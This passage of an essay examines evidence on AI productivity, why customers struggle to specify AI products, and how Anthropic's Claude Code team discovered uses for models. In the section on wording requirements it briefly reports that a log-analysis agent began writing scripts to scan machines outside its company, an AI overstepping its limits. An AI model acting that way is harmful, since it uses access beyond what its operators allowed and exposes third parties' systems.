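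METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, with a range from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new participants, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with a range from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR believes the true benefit was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore not a sound estimate for later tools, and the follow-up doesn't show whether developers have become better at judging AI's effect.

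Users' estimates have risen. METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can exaggerate the benefit because people take on jobs that AI makes quick. For example, a researcher may build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but might never have built it without AI because it wasn't worth a week's work.

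The survey answers are also open to doubt. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Even so, METR thinks gains close to the survey's averages are plausible.

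### Does experience correct the errors?

Practice did not correct the developers' estimates of AI's effect in METR's first trial, which were almost the same afterwards as before. The developers also showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. One reason may be that a developer who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long the same task would have taken without it.

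People make a similar mistake on tasks that last a minute or two. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,691 participants, using GPT-4o and simple tasks such as adding numbers or writing a thank-you note. People expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5 seconds, a saving small enough to be due to chance. They judged their unaided speed well but underestimated the time needed with AI, because they had to write a prompt and read the reply. On the easiest versions of the tasks, using AI took ten seconds longer.

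In the third experiment, some participants had to use AI for their first two tasks and others had to work alone. When they could choose whether to use AI for the next two, those who had started with it used it on 44.5% of the tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Working alone was faster, but those who had started with AI were less likely to agree that it was. The experiment took place in a single session, so the results may reflect momentum more than a lasting change in belief. Still, using AI does not automatically make people better at judging it.

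Clear feedback helps people judge what an AI system can do, though not everyone learns from it. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 participants assign 60 mathematics problems to either a person or an AI system. Each problem was labeled as easy or hard for people, and participants found out after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to AI. When the AI had a name and a chatty manner, 55% of participants settled on that policy and 34% chose AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% settled on the best policy and 15% chose AI for everything. The groups were small, but the result suggests that making a product seem human can make its limits harder to learn. People probably learn more slowly in real work, which has far more than two kinds of task and seldom comes with such labels.

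Knowledge of the work may matter more than experience with AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A Claude model read each transcript and rated how well the user seemed to understand the task. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if they knew exactly which accounting rules a script had to follow. The comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value and several other differences between sessions.

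| Outcome | Novices | Users rated intermediate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Success with firm evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Abandoned, among sessions that ran into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Occupation made less difference. People in software occupations had verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for people in other occupations. The largest improvement was between novices and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to provide most of the benefit.

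However, the ratings of expertise may partly reflect how well a session went. One sign the model used was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, and a user whose session is going badly may look less expert. Anthropic also has no record of how the same people would have done without AI. That comparison matters because the developers in METR's first trial slowed down most on the tasks they knew best, where they were probably already fast.

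The study does not measure calibration. Experts may succeed more often because they recognise bad answers, even if they are no better at predicting when the AI will give one. The consultants' results suggest that being able to recognise a bad answer isn't enough. They had the knowledge to solve the brand case, but some of those with AI evidently didn't use that knowledge to check GPT-4's answer.

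### Under-use is harder to see

Most of this evidence concerns over-reliance, which means accepting wrong answers from AI or giving it work that people would do better. Under-use means keeping work that AI would do better. Researchers seldom measure it, partly because of how they design their experiments. GPT-4 tended to be wrong about the brand case, so trusting it too little could do little harm. Nearly all the consultants who had access to AI used it, so there were few refusals to study. Under-use is also harder to notice at work, because a bad AI answer may lead to a complaint, while a report that took four hours to write by hand looks normal even if AI would have cut the time to one.

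Under-use can nevertheless be the more expensive mistake. In Dreyfuss and Raux's repeated experiment, people solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while AI solved 66% of both. With equal numbers of each, the possible policies have these success rates:

| Who does the work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| People do the easy problems and AI the hard ones | 72% |
| AI does everything | 66% |
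| People do everything | 50.5% |

Using AI for everything does 6 percentage points worse than the best policy, while refusing to use it does more than 21 points worse. The researchers had chosen these problems to tempt people into relying on AI too much, and about eight in nine participants chose either the best policy or AI for everything. With different tasks, using AI for everything could easily be worse than refusing to use it.

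The diagram experiment also gives some evidence of under-use. Participants who had seen the tool succeed nine times out of ten bid an average of 27 cents for a chance to win 50. A risk-neutral person who expected a 90% success rate would have bid 45. Those who had seen it succeed five times out of ten bid an average of 21 cents, much closer to the 25 cents that record would justify. Risk aversion may explain part of the gap. Participants also had to write their own prompts, so some may have doubted themselves more than the tool.

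Human projection could lead users to trust AI too little and then too much. In a theoretical model by Dreyfuss and Raux, AI improves over time but still makes errors that look silly to people, so users keep dismissing it even for work it already does well. Once they adopt it, they use it for everything, including tasks that people still do better. Slow updating of beliefs would delay adoption further, as would Gans's abstention trap, in which people who avoid a tool don't see it improve.

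A firm could measure under-use by running the system on a random sample of the jobs that staff did without AI. Someone who doesn't know which version the AI produced could then compare the quality, and the firm could compare the total time, including prompting and checking. Asking staff when they would use AI is easier but less reliable. Yu and colleagues found that people said they would use AI for 33% of simple tasks, while a separate group used it for 47%. Hardly anyone expected to need AI to add 27 and 56 or to name the colour that black and white make, but at least a fifth of participants used it for such questions when a chatbot was available just below the answer box.

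## Why can customers not say what an AI product should do?

Most of the people in these experiments had seen an AI system's answers before they misjudged it. A customer who writes a specification has less to go on, because the product does not exist yet. The argument that customers cannot specify AI products begins with what a specification demands of its author:

1. The author must know roughly what is feasible.
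2. The author must be able to put acceptable behaviour into words.
3. The author must be able to trust that both will still hold at delivery.

Payroll software meets all of these conditions. Suppliers know that a computer can calculate tax, the law defines the right answer, and a program that is correct in June will still be correct in December unless the law changes. An AI product that accepts whatever a user types may meet none of these conditions.

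### Feasibility, wording and stability

Before chatbots arrived, customers were already unsure what AI could do. *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023) asked practitioners about their problems with requirements. The most common answer was that it was unclear what AI models can and cannot do, which got 17 votes, compared with 13 for defining the requirements themselves. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of people who build such products. Unrealistic expectations were among the most commonly reported problems. Customers, managers and even other team members held them because they knew too little about AI. A customer might, for example, demand a fraud detector that never raises a false alarm, without realising that it would probably miss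 many frauds. But these studies date from 2022 or earlier, when a typical product used a model for one job, so a supplier could measure the error rate on that job and tell the customer what to expect.

Acceptable behaviour is harder to describe when the output is a conversation or a series of actions. For *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 people who build agents for a living. One said there is always a requirement for the model to "work well", which people partly state and partly assume. Another had built an agent to analyse computer logs and given it the persona of an analyst. It took the role too literally and began writing scripts to scan machines outside the company. Presumably nobody had thought to forbid that, and no customer could list everything a sensible employee knows not to do. People also tend to revise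 their criteria once they see real outputs.

Even if a customer is well informed and articulate, the product may change before it arrives. *Prototyping Multimodal GenAI Real-Time Agents with Counterfactual Replays and Hybrid Wizard-of-Oz* (2025) notes that frequent model updates may alter how an AI system behaves. A supplier can avoid updates for a while by staying on one version of a model, but the customer misses the improvements, and outputs still vary from one run to the next.

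### Ten tasks, six of which work

An invented example shows how much damage can come just from not knowing what is feasible. The shop from the earlier sections is considering an AI system for ten tasks. The system can do six of them. The shop also expects it to do six, but only four of those are tasks it can do.

| | Shop expects it to work | Shop expects it to fail |
|---|---|---|
| System can do it | 4 tasks | 2 tasks |
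| System cannot do it | 2 tasks | 2 tasks |

If the shop writes a specification from its expectations, two of the six tasks it orders will fail, and it will leave out two that would have worked, even though it is exactly right about how capable the system is on average. Four of its six choices will work, while someone who picked six of the ten tasks at random would get 3.6 right on average, so the shop does barely better than it would by guessing.

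The shop will probably notice the two failures, in testing or when its own customers complain, but it will probably miss the two omissions, because nobody tests tasks that were not ordered. Both sides may therefore conclude that the system can do only four useful things when it can do six.

A supplier of ordinary software would cross the two impossible tasks off the list at the first meeting and suggest the two that the shop had missed. If an AI supplier doesn't know which tasks will work either, someone has to try all ten. Running each task twenty times takes only 200 runs, which is manageable. But a product with an empty text box can't be tested this way, because there is no list of tasks to work through.

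A correct list would also go out of date. Suppose the shop tests everything in January and orders a product that does the six tasks that work. By June, a new model can do eight, so the specification again leaves out two tasks that would work, even though nobody has made a mistake.

### A comment in a Google Doc

Ben Stein co-founded Teammates, which sells AI agents as digital colleagues. Each agent has a name, a personality and its own accounts in the office software its human colleagues use. Stein's favourite, Stacy Hand, has a hamster avatar and writes in teenage slang. It answers email, takes part in Slack channels and shares documents.

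Stein (2025), in *Shipping Products When You Don't Know What They Can Do*, recalls a customer who asked whether they could tag their agent in a comment on a Google Doc. They could, because the agent had a Google account, but Stein could not predict what the agent would do in response. Teammates had not set up a webhook, an automatic message that would alert the agent to a new comment. Google would presumably send the agent an email, as it does for human users, but Stein did not know whether the email would contain the comment, enough of its context, or only a link.

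Stein never tells the audience how it turned out. Anyone at Teammates could have filled this gap in their knowledge in a minute by tagging the agent, but there are many such gaps, for which Stein gives two reasons. Builders cannot know the full extent of a language model's knowledge and abilities. They may not know how a database works internally either, but it has a defined set of operations, which a model lacks. Customers' expectations are also unlimited, because they can type any kind of request into a free-text box, whereas a button labelled "Help me write" suggests only one kind.

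Stein then imagined specifying the feature in the usual way. The specification would have to cover whether the agent has access to the document, whether the agent owns it, whether the comment is addressed to the agent, and whether other people have joined the thread. These four yes-or-no conditions give 16 situations. A customer who can tag the agent in Google Docs will soon want to do the same in Linear, Figma and LinkedIn, and covering all four products raises the total to 64. Teammates did not want to become a company that builds commenting software.

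General rules would shorten that list. "Reply only when someone addresses you" settles half of the situations. But a rule in a prompt works only as well as the model applies it, and the model may apply it less reliably in some cases than in others, such as a two-line comment versus a long argument among six people. Programmers don't have this problem when they write such a rule into ordinary software.

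Stein's solution is to specify less. Teammates decides which actions an agent may take, such as commenting or sending email, and then finds out what the agent does with them. Stein had already seen a plausible requirement turn out badly. Users hated it when agents asked plenty of clarifying questions, as the first specification said they should.

Stein still sees a use for specifications and suggests several thresholds for acceptable behaviour, as examples and not as measurements of Teammates' product. An agent might have to get its tone right, a little snarky without being mean, 80% of the time. A version should ship only if it passes a set of tests at least 90% of the time. An agent should refuse a refund 100% of the time when the customer cannot prove the purchase.

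A shop could have written the refund rule without having seen an AI system. Testing alone can't establish that an agent obeys it, because an agent that passes 300 tests without a mistake can still have an error rate of about 1%. But ordinary software can enforce the rule by blocking the payment if there is no proof of purchase, whatever the model outputs. The rule about tone is much harder to write in advance. Someone has to read many replies to decide which ones are mean, and it isn't obvious why the threshold should be 80% rather than 95%.

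These uncertainties also made sales meetings awkward. A product manager usually either describes the product's future or tells the customer frankly what works today. Stein's account of the future sounded like witchcraft to customers, and Stein couldn't fully describe what the product could already do. So Stein tells them that "we need to figure this out together," and that a customer who expects something different isn't ready for this kind of product. This is candid, but it also benefits the seller, because customers help find out what the product they bought can do.

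Teammates is an extreme case because few companies sell anything so open-ended. The interviews by Cannavale and colleagues suggest that milder versions of the problem are common. Of the 36 practitioners, 24 contributed to the finding that requirements take shape as a team builds an agent, watches it and revises what it asks for. One said that clients describe a "pain point" and the team builds a first version on the spot. The interviews cannot show that the same projects would have gone worse with a fixed specification. Some teams may start building simply because it is more convenient.

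### Interviewing people about something they have never used

Product teams have long known that customers struggle to describe products that don't exist, so interviewers ask when the person last had to do a certain job and how it went. Gothelf points out in *How to Run Customer Interviews for a Capability* that this fails for a new AI capability, because there is no past experience to ask about. Most teams then describe their idea and ask whether people would use it. People tend to say yes, partly out of politeness and partly because they imagine themselves as more organised and patient than they are.

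Gothelf proposes three replacements. One is to ask how the person does the job now, since the need is almost never new even if the capability is. They may rely on a spreadsheet that somebody updates by hand, or on a colleague's knowledge. The parts people apologise for are especially informative because they show where the current method causes trouble and how much trouble people will tolerate.

Another option is to create the missing experience and then ask customers about it. A team can build a quick prototype, do the job openly by hand for a few customers for a couple of weeks, or run what designers call a Wizard of Oz test, in which a hidden person does the work behind a convincing interface. The hidden person will make human mistakes, so the team may learn that customers want their refunds settled by chat, but not how they react when an AI system handles a hard case well and then botches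 an easy one. A prototype that uses the real model avoids this problem.

The interviewer can also ask about the decision that the product would change. At the shop, the interviewer would ask who approves refunds and what information they use, when an approval last went wrong and how much that cost, and how the shop could tell a month later whether a decision had been correct. The answers provide a measure of success without requiring anyone to evaluate a feature they have never seen. The shop might answer that a supervisor approves about 40 refunds a day, that one in fifty goes to the wrong person, and that each mistake costs £60. A supplier could then work out that mistakes cost the shop about £48 a day, and that a system with twice the error rate would have to save more than £48 a day in staff time to make up for the extra mistakes.

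Gothelf offers this as professional advice, without a trial showing that it leads to better products. But it weakens the claim that customers cannot say what an AI product should do, because the shop's answers already supply much of a specification.

### Push, pull and the problem of what counts as demand

Economists had a similar debate for decades about whether companies direct their research towards what the market wants (demand-pull), or whether a technical advance comes first and companies then look for ways to sell it (technology-push). By the 1970s, several studies of individual firms had concluded that market demand was the dominant influence on innovation.

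*The influence of market demand upon innovation* (Mowery and Rosenberg, 1979) reviewed those studies and found that they had not shown this. Most of them defined demand so broadly that it covered many other influences. Economists define demand as the amount people would buy at a given price, which is much narrower than a need. The paper concluded that supply and demand are both crucial. *A research retrospective of innovation inception and success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1994) examined eight key studies and still found the evidence inconclusive.

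Arguments about AI products can be loose in the same way. Every successful product meets some need, so anyone can describe it afterwards as customer-led. Shops have always wanted to settle refund requests quickly, so that wish can't explain why companies started selling agents to do it in the 2020s. The arrival of capable models can, but it doesn't explain why shops pay for refund agents rather than agents that write poems.

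People sometimes discover a need and its solution at the same time. In 1970 Bernard Sadow, who worked for a luggage company, was hauling two heavy suitcases through an airport when he saw a worker rolling a machine along on a wheeled skid. Back at work, he put casters on a suitcase. Von Hippel and von Krogh (2016), in *Identifying Viable “Need–Solution Pairs”*, use the story to argue that people often recognise a problem only when they see something that would solve it. They acknowledge that they have only illustrative examples. If they are right, showing customers what an AI system can do is also a way to learn what they need.

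### What von Hippel's customers knew

Most potential users of a very novel product lack the experience to give market researchers accurate information, according to *Lead Users* (1986) by the economist Eric von Hippel. His *Predicting the Source of Innovation* (1988) supports this with experiments on problem solving. In one, people learned a complicated formula for measuring out water with jars, and 81% kept using it on later problems that had a simpler solution. Nobody in a comparison group that hadn't learned the formula used it. Familiarity with existing cameras could likewise have kept people from thinking of instant photographs before Edwin Land invented the Polaroid camera.

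Von Hippel still advised companies to ask customers, but which customers to ask depended on how fast the industry changed. In slow-moving industries such as steel, new products resemble old ones, so typical users can judge them well enough. In fast-moving industries, he advised companies to look for lead users, who have a need months or years before most of the market and stand to gain a lot from meeting it. In the 1980s, for example, engineers already designing unusually dense circuit boards could tell software makers what other engineers would soon need.

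Some lead users go beyond stating a need and build a working solution. Users had developed 82% of the commercialised scientific instruments in one study, and 63% of the innovations in equipment for making semiconductors and electronic assemblies in another (von Hippel and Urban, 1988). People who build their own tools on top of a language model may be doing the same today, and they don't need a laboratory. But their knowledge of what works may soon be out of date, because a new model can make their workarounds unnecessary.

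Von Hippel also explained why customers who understand their needs still have trouble conveying them. In *“Sticky Information” and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994), information is "sticky" when it is expensive to move to the place where someone needs it, in a form they can use. People often cannot put what they know into words, and they may not know which details matter. One interviewee in an earlier study gave the example of copying a gravity wave detector. The critical detail, which nobody would think to mention, might be that the technician always weighted the glued parts with a copy of the journal *Physical Review*.

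When the user's knowledge of needs and the manufacturer's knowledge of solutions are both sticky, meaning hard to transfer, the work has to go back and forth between them. The user describes a need, the manufacturer builds a prototype, and the user tries it and changes the description. Von Hippel and Marcie Tyre studied 27 breakdowns of machines that assemble circuit boards. To diagnose each one, the work moved between the factory and the development laboratory, two to three hours apart by car, about twice on average and up to seven times.

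The same research looked at two new machines built to fixed specifications. Von Hippel and von Krogh recount that both failed repeatedly in the factory, most often because the specification had left out something about the place where the machine would work. Customers have therefore long been unable to write complete specifications, even for products much more predictable than a chatbot.

### When the supplier does not know either

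Often nobody knows what an AI product can do, whereas in von Hippel's account the manufacturer knows what its technology can do, though that knowledge may be hard to pass on. The model's developer knows how it trained the model, the product's maker knows the harness, and the shop knows how its refunds work. But none of them knows which refund requests the system will mishandle until someone runs it on refund requests.

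This is still a difference of degree. Drug companies do not know what a new molecule will do in patients, and the makers of the circuit-board machines did not know how their machines would behave in a factory. But a drug remains the same molecule after the trials, and a machine that places chips is only asked to place chips. An AI product can combine uncertain abilities with an unlimited range of requests, and its supplier may replace the model within months. After one such upgrade, Stein noticed that agents had begun querying the database to check whether they had added a row correctly, which nobody at Teammates had told them to do.

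AI also makes it much faster to find out. Von Hippel's engineers had to drive for hours between factory and laboratory, while a shop and its supplier can watch a model attempt a real refund request within a minute. Gothelf says that a working version of a new capability often takes only an afternoon. Companies wrote detailed specifications partly because building the wrong thing was expensive. If a first attempt takes less time than the meetings needed to specify it, skipping the specification can make sense even for a customer who could have written a good one. This argument is separate from the claim that customers cannot specify AI products, and for small projects it may be stronger.

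A prototype can quickly show that a system is able to do something, but measuring how often it fails takes many trials. Some failures are too harmful to risk even once.

### Who has to find the uses?

Language models resemble what economists call general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg developed the idea in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995), and their examples include the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors. Such a technology spreads through many industries, keeps improving, and makes it more rewarding for those industries to innovate. Better electric motors made it worthwhile to redesign factories, and the redesigned factories increased demand for better motors.

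Neither side collects all the benefit of its own inventions, so Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect both to invest too little and too late. A company that builds refund software gains when models improve, but has little influence over what model developers work on. It may put off building a costly workaround that the next model could make pointless. The developer may see little reason to make its models better at refunds until someone has built a product that shops will pay for.

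This suggests that the right starting point depends on whether a company develops a general-purpose model or builds on one. The developer cannot start with one shop's refund requests, because the model has to serve thousands of industries whose needs the developer doesn't know. A company that builds on the model can choose one industry and learn its needs thoroughly. "Start from the technology" is therefore much better advice for OpenAI than for a firm with six employees and one kind of customer, although the small firm still has to keep trying out what new models can do.

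### What customers can still say

Many people who build AI products would accept that customers don't know what is possible, but object that customers do know what their problems are. pipclairebrown makes both points in *What problem are you really solving with your fancy new AI feature?*, drawing on experience at a software company called Elyos. Customers there ask for a better search function when an agent could do the work they need the search for, or for a faster form when the form need not exist. A company that builds exactly what they ask for will "ship a 2022 product", but customers "still know more than you do" about their problems.

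The same essay shows what can happen when companies start with the technology. Customers complained that products they use were pushing AI add-ons they had never requested. One felt that "everything I’ve asked for for years has just been ignored" and saw no point in offering further opinions. A company that annoys its customers may lose its best source of information about what to build, a harm that a count of failed features would miss. A handful of complaints cannot show how often this happens. Stein argues that most product management tools must change, but still says that teams should keep listening to customers and solving real problems.

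Customers can also specify what a system is allowed to do without knowing what it is able to do. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) argues that builders tend to leave implicit in prompts and scripts what an agent may do, when it must hand over to a person and what counts as success. The paper proposes first checking whether the job needs an agent, then writing down the limits of delegated action. The shop could say that the system may refund up to £50, must pass any mention of a lawyer to a supervisor and may never change a customer's bank details. These rules would still be valid if the model got better or worse. The harness can enforce the limits on refunds and bank details in ordinary code, but recognising every mention of a lawyer may take a model, so that rule is less certain to hold.

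Limits alone are not a full specification, because a system that refuses every request would satisfy them. The shop also has to say how many requests the system should settle and how well, and the supplier can't promise those results before testing.

Some AI products are narrow enough to specify in the traditional way. Cannavale and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had worked on a small, well-defined agent project. The team wrote a simple specification at the start, and its first requirements turned out to be "pretty spot on". A program that reads the totals from invoices could also be specified this way, because the right answers are already in the shop's accounts. The supplier can run the program on 500 old invoices and measure its error rate before anyone signs a contract.

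### Where the claim holds

The claim therefore holds better for some products than for others. The entries in this table are judgements about how well some of the examples above meet the three conditions.

| Product | Can anyone tell beforehand what will work? | Can the customer describe a good result? | Will the answers last until delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading totals from invoices | Yes, after a test on old invoices | Yes, completely | Yes, if the supplier keeps the same model or repeats the test |
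| Settling refund requests | Partly, because some customers will write things that nobody expected | Amounts and limits, yes; tone, only after seeing replies | The limits will, but the error rate may not |
| A general office assistant | Only for the tasks that someone has tried | Mostly case by case | No, because new uses keep appearing |

The claim that customers cannot say what an AI product should do is mostly right about the general office assistant and mostly wrong about the invoices. Refunds fall in between, as many business uses of AI probably do. For these uses, a customer can state the outcome, the limits and the consequences of mistakes before anyone builds the system. But the customer cannot reliably list the cases the system will handle, and the supplier usually can't either.

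Someone therefore has to try the system on real work, but they can start from either a customer's need or the technology. One team might start from a need by running a model on the shop's 40 daily refund requests, while another might start from the technology by giving a model access to the shop's email and looking for anything useful. The first team will learn more quickly whether refunds are worth automating, but the second is more likely to come across the two tasks that the shop would never have thought to ask for.

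## How do product teams find out what a model is good for?

A team that gives a model access to a shop's email and looks for anything useful is practising technology-led discovery. Most of what it tries will fail, so it needs a cheap way to try many things and a way to notice which ones people keep using. The people who built Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, describe working in roughly this cycle:

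1. Try the model on many tasks, including some that it will probably fail.
2. Release a rough version early, often to colleagues first.
3. Watch what people do with it, especially when they use it for something it was not built for.
4. Turn common workarounds into features or new products.
5. Start again when a new model comes out, and remove whatever it no longer needs.

### A program that nobody asked for

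*亲历者讲述：Claude Code是怎样炼成的？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 字母榜, summarises a history of Claude Code that Anthropic published in July 2026. The company's first attempt at a product, in 2022, was a coding assistant that suggested answers inside a programmer's editor. Its researchers later built clide, an internal command-line tool that was slow to start and awkward to use. The engineer Boris Cherny, who joined the company's experimental Labs team in September 2024, once pasted a description of a problem into clide and got back a complete code change of five to ten lines, which he had never seen a tool do.

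Cherny spent a month building odd prototypes, most of which never came near release. One was a small chat program he wrote to learn how to call Anthropic's models. He says in Y Combinator's *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny* that nobody had asked for it. It ran in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, so he wouldn't have to build a graphical interface. He gave the model a tool for running commands and asked what music he was listening to, and the model used the tool to find the answer without being told how.

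Cherny's announcement of the program to the rest of the company got two or three likes. The next day he saw a colleague using it to write code. In Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a 2025 interview, he recalls giving it to the core team and then to all of Anthropic's engineers and researchers, and watching the chart of daily users go "vertical". According to Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked whether Cherny was forcing engineers to use it.

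Claude Code was not an immediate hit when Anthropic released it in February 2025. Early testers liked the idea but ran into many bugs. An Anthropic performance engineer found that it could handle only a narrow range of his team's tasks. Its popularity grew over the following months, helped by the release of the Claude 4 models in May.

Anthropic had been training its models to code since 2021 and already knew it wanted a coding product, so the search was less open than the story about the music suggests. Cherny's experiments mainly settled the product's form. Most coding tools of the time suggested code inside an editor, while his program could run commands and change files itself.

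### Latent demand

Latent demand is a want that users show by how they already use a product, often in ways it wasn't designed for, before anyone asks for it. In *Head of Claude Code*, an interview for Lenny's Newsletter (transcribed by Versolexis), Cherny calls it the most important principle in product work. In his first example, 40% of the posts in Facebook groups in 2016 were about buying and selling, so Facebook built a marketplace.

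Cherny has traced two features of Claude Code to users' habits in the same way. One is CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that the program reads automatically. Programmers had already been writing notes for the model and telling it to read them. The other is plan mode, in which the model proposes a plan before it changes anything. Users had been asking for this in their prompts, and the feature adds a sentence asking the model not to write any code yet. In the 2025 interview with Latent Space, however, Cherny said the team had considered elaborate designs for giving the model a memory, then shipped the instruction file because it was the simplest thing that could work. The two accounts are compatible, but they leave it unclear how much watching users influenced the team.

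The stronger example is Cowork, a version of the agent for people who do not program. According to the Versolexis transcript, Cherny's team noticed over about six months that many people were using Claude Code for tasks other than programming. One was growing tomatoes, another was analysing their own genome, and a third was recovering wedding photographs from a damaged hard drive. A data scientist at Anthropic had learned to install it and was using it to query databases. Terminals are unpleasant for beginners, so people who put up with one probably wanted the result quite badly. A small team put the agent into Anthropic's desktop app in ten days, and Cherny says it was an immediate hit.

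Facebook had a percentage, whereas Cherny gives only anecdotes about Claude Code. Anecdotes can show that a use exists but not how many people share it, so a team that relied on them could end up building software for a small group, such as tomato growers. Even good usage data needs interpretation. Cherny's other Facebook example is its dating service, which began when the company noticed that 60% of profile views were of people of the opposite sex who weren't friends with the viewer. Some of those viewers may have wanted a date, but others were surely just curious.

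Watching users can also correct a product manager's judgement. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu, then Claude Code's head of product, describes a feature that lets people control a session on their computer from a phone. She saw little need for it because she ran her own tasks on remote servers. After its release, many users told her they plugged in their laptops every night and directed Claude Code from the sofa. A specification based on Wu's own habits would probably have left this feature out.

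### Staff as the first customers

Wu says that the time from idea to build at Anthropic has fallen from six to twelve months to perhaps a week. Spotify says in its *Q&A* with Anthropic that anyone at the music company with an idea can have a working prototype in an hour or two. When teams can build prototypes this quickly, choosing among them becomes harder than building them.

Claude Code's team decides which features to release publicly partly by giving them first to Anthropic's staff and some early customers. The team releases a feature to the public only if enough people use it and enough of them keep using it. This test is stricter than asking people whether they like an idea, because it depends on whether they still use the feature after the novelty has worn off.

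But Anthropic's staff are unusual customers. They are mostly technical, and in 2025 they used Claude Code for free. Outside users were then spending an average of about $6 a day, according to Latent Space, or about $120 over a month of 20 working days. That was six times the price of a $20 monthly subscription to Cursor, a rival coding tool. Heavy use inside the company showed that programmers found Claude Code useful when it was free, but it was much weaker evidence that others would pay for it.

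Building with a product can also expose faults that reading about it does not. Jess Yan, who manages Anthropic's service for running agents on remote servers, writes in *Product development in the agentic era* that a specification can read elegantly and still fail the first time someone builds on it. Her team changed the design several times after building agents with early versions, and she believes that weeks of reviewing documents would not have revealed the same problems. The team still had a specification, but tried it out before treating it as settled.

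### Why do features disappear?

Many parts of a harness exist to make up for something the model does badly. When a new model does that thing well, the part becomes unnecessary and can even do harm. Cherny told Y Combinator in February 2026 that no part of Claude Code was more than six months old.

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the team, told Willison that Anthropic had cut Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request, by 80% for its newest models. The older prompt contained many examples of good behaviour, but the newer models did better without them because their own ideas were more creative than the examples. The team also removed the special file-search tools, since the model could use the computer's ordinary search commands.

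A rule that helps one model can hold back its successor. Wu says the prompt used to tell Claude to always test changes to what users see on the screen. She also says some of the prompt's instructions were right about 90% of the time. If this was one of them, it would have been wrong for trivial edits, such as changing one word on a button. Following it would still help a model that could judge correctly only 70% of the time whether a test was needed, but it would hurt a model that judged correctly 97% of the time. This is why Anthropic still gives its older models the full prompt.

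OpenAI gives similar advice in its guidance for GPT-5.6, which Willison quotes. The company reports that shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding tests and cut the amount of text processed by 41–66%. Two competitors reached the same conclusion about different models, which makes it more credible, although each relied on its own tests.

Features can also be a poor investment even when they work. Cherny estimates in the Versolexis transcript that extra scaffolding around a model might improve its performance by 10–20%, but says the next model then wipes out the gain. The shop with 40 refund requests a day gets about 1,200 a month. If a workaround raised the share its system settles correctly from 60% to 70%, and a new model made the workaround unnecessary after three months, the shop would get 360 more correct settlements. At £2 of staff time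 saved on each, the workaround would be worth £720, which would not pay for many days of a programmer's work. A supplier with a hundred such shops would gain £72,000 and should probably build it.

Some features survive because they help the user rather than the model. Claude Code still has a separate tool for editing files, although the model could edit them with ordinary commands, because the tool lets the program display each change and ask for approval. Wu says that new users like this, while people who let the agent work without interruption would hardly miss it. In Latent Space's *Claude Code’s Next Era* (2026), Shihipar explains why the instruction file may eventually disappear. The file format may well be temporary, but much of what people put in it is knowledge about their own project, which a model will still need.

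### Overhang inside the company

Cherny told Y Combinator that there was an "insane feeling of product overhang" when he started, because models had abilities that no product used. This capability overhang is the main economic argument for technology-led discovery, because people who experiment can find the unused abilities without waiting for better models or customer requests.

An overhang can persist even among the people who know a product best. Cherny, who created Claude Code, was once looking for a memory leak, a fault that made it use more and more memory until it crashed. He took a snapshot of the memory and examined it with the usual specialist tools. A newer colleague just asked Claude Code to find the leak. It took the same kind of snapshot, wrote a small program to analyse it, and produced a fix before Cherny did. Cherny says he was still working from his experience of older models,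 which is an example of what Gans calls an abstention trap.

Cat Wu retries tasks that earlier models failed. According to AI Engineer's *Cat Wu*, she asked one model after another to add a table tool to Excalidraw, a drawing program. The models failed for months, until one succeeded well enough for her team to demonstrate the result live.

### Building for a model that does not exist yet

The team also builds products for abilities that models do not yet have. Cherny advises founders to build for the model of six months from now. In the history that 字母榜 summarises, Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, says a team has to build something that works only 20–30% of the time today, because it may work 80% of the time with the next model and more than 90% with the one after that. If a team waits until the model is ready, others will be selling their products while it is still designing its own.

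Cherny describes Claude Code both as using an existing overhang and as a bet on the future, and it was probably both. The models of late 2024 could already run commands and explore files, though hardly any products let them. But they did not write code well enough for professionals to rely on them. Product teams could discover right away, by experimenting, that the models could run commands and explore files, but reliable coding required better models.

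Betting on future models also affected the design. Cherny told Latent Space that a team seeking broad appeal in 2025 would have built something like Cursor, with a polished interface around the model. His team kept to the bare terminal partly because it expected the model to improve too quickly for a more elaborate interface to keep up. Yet Cursor was valued at $9 billion at the time, so building for existing models could also pay very well. Anthropic later made Claude Code available on phones, in web browsers and in code editors, where users were more comfortable.

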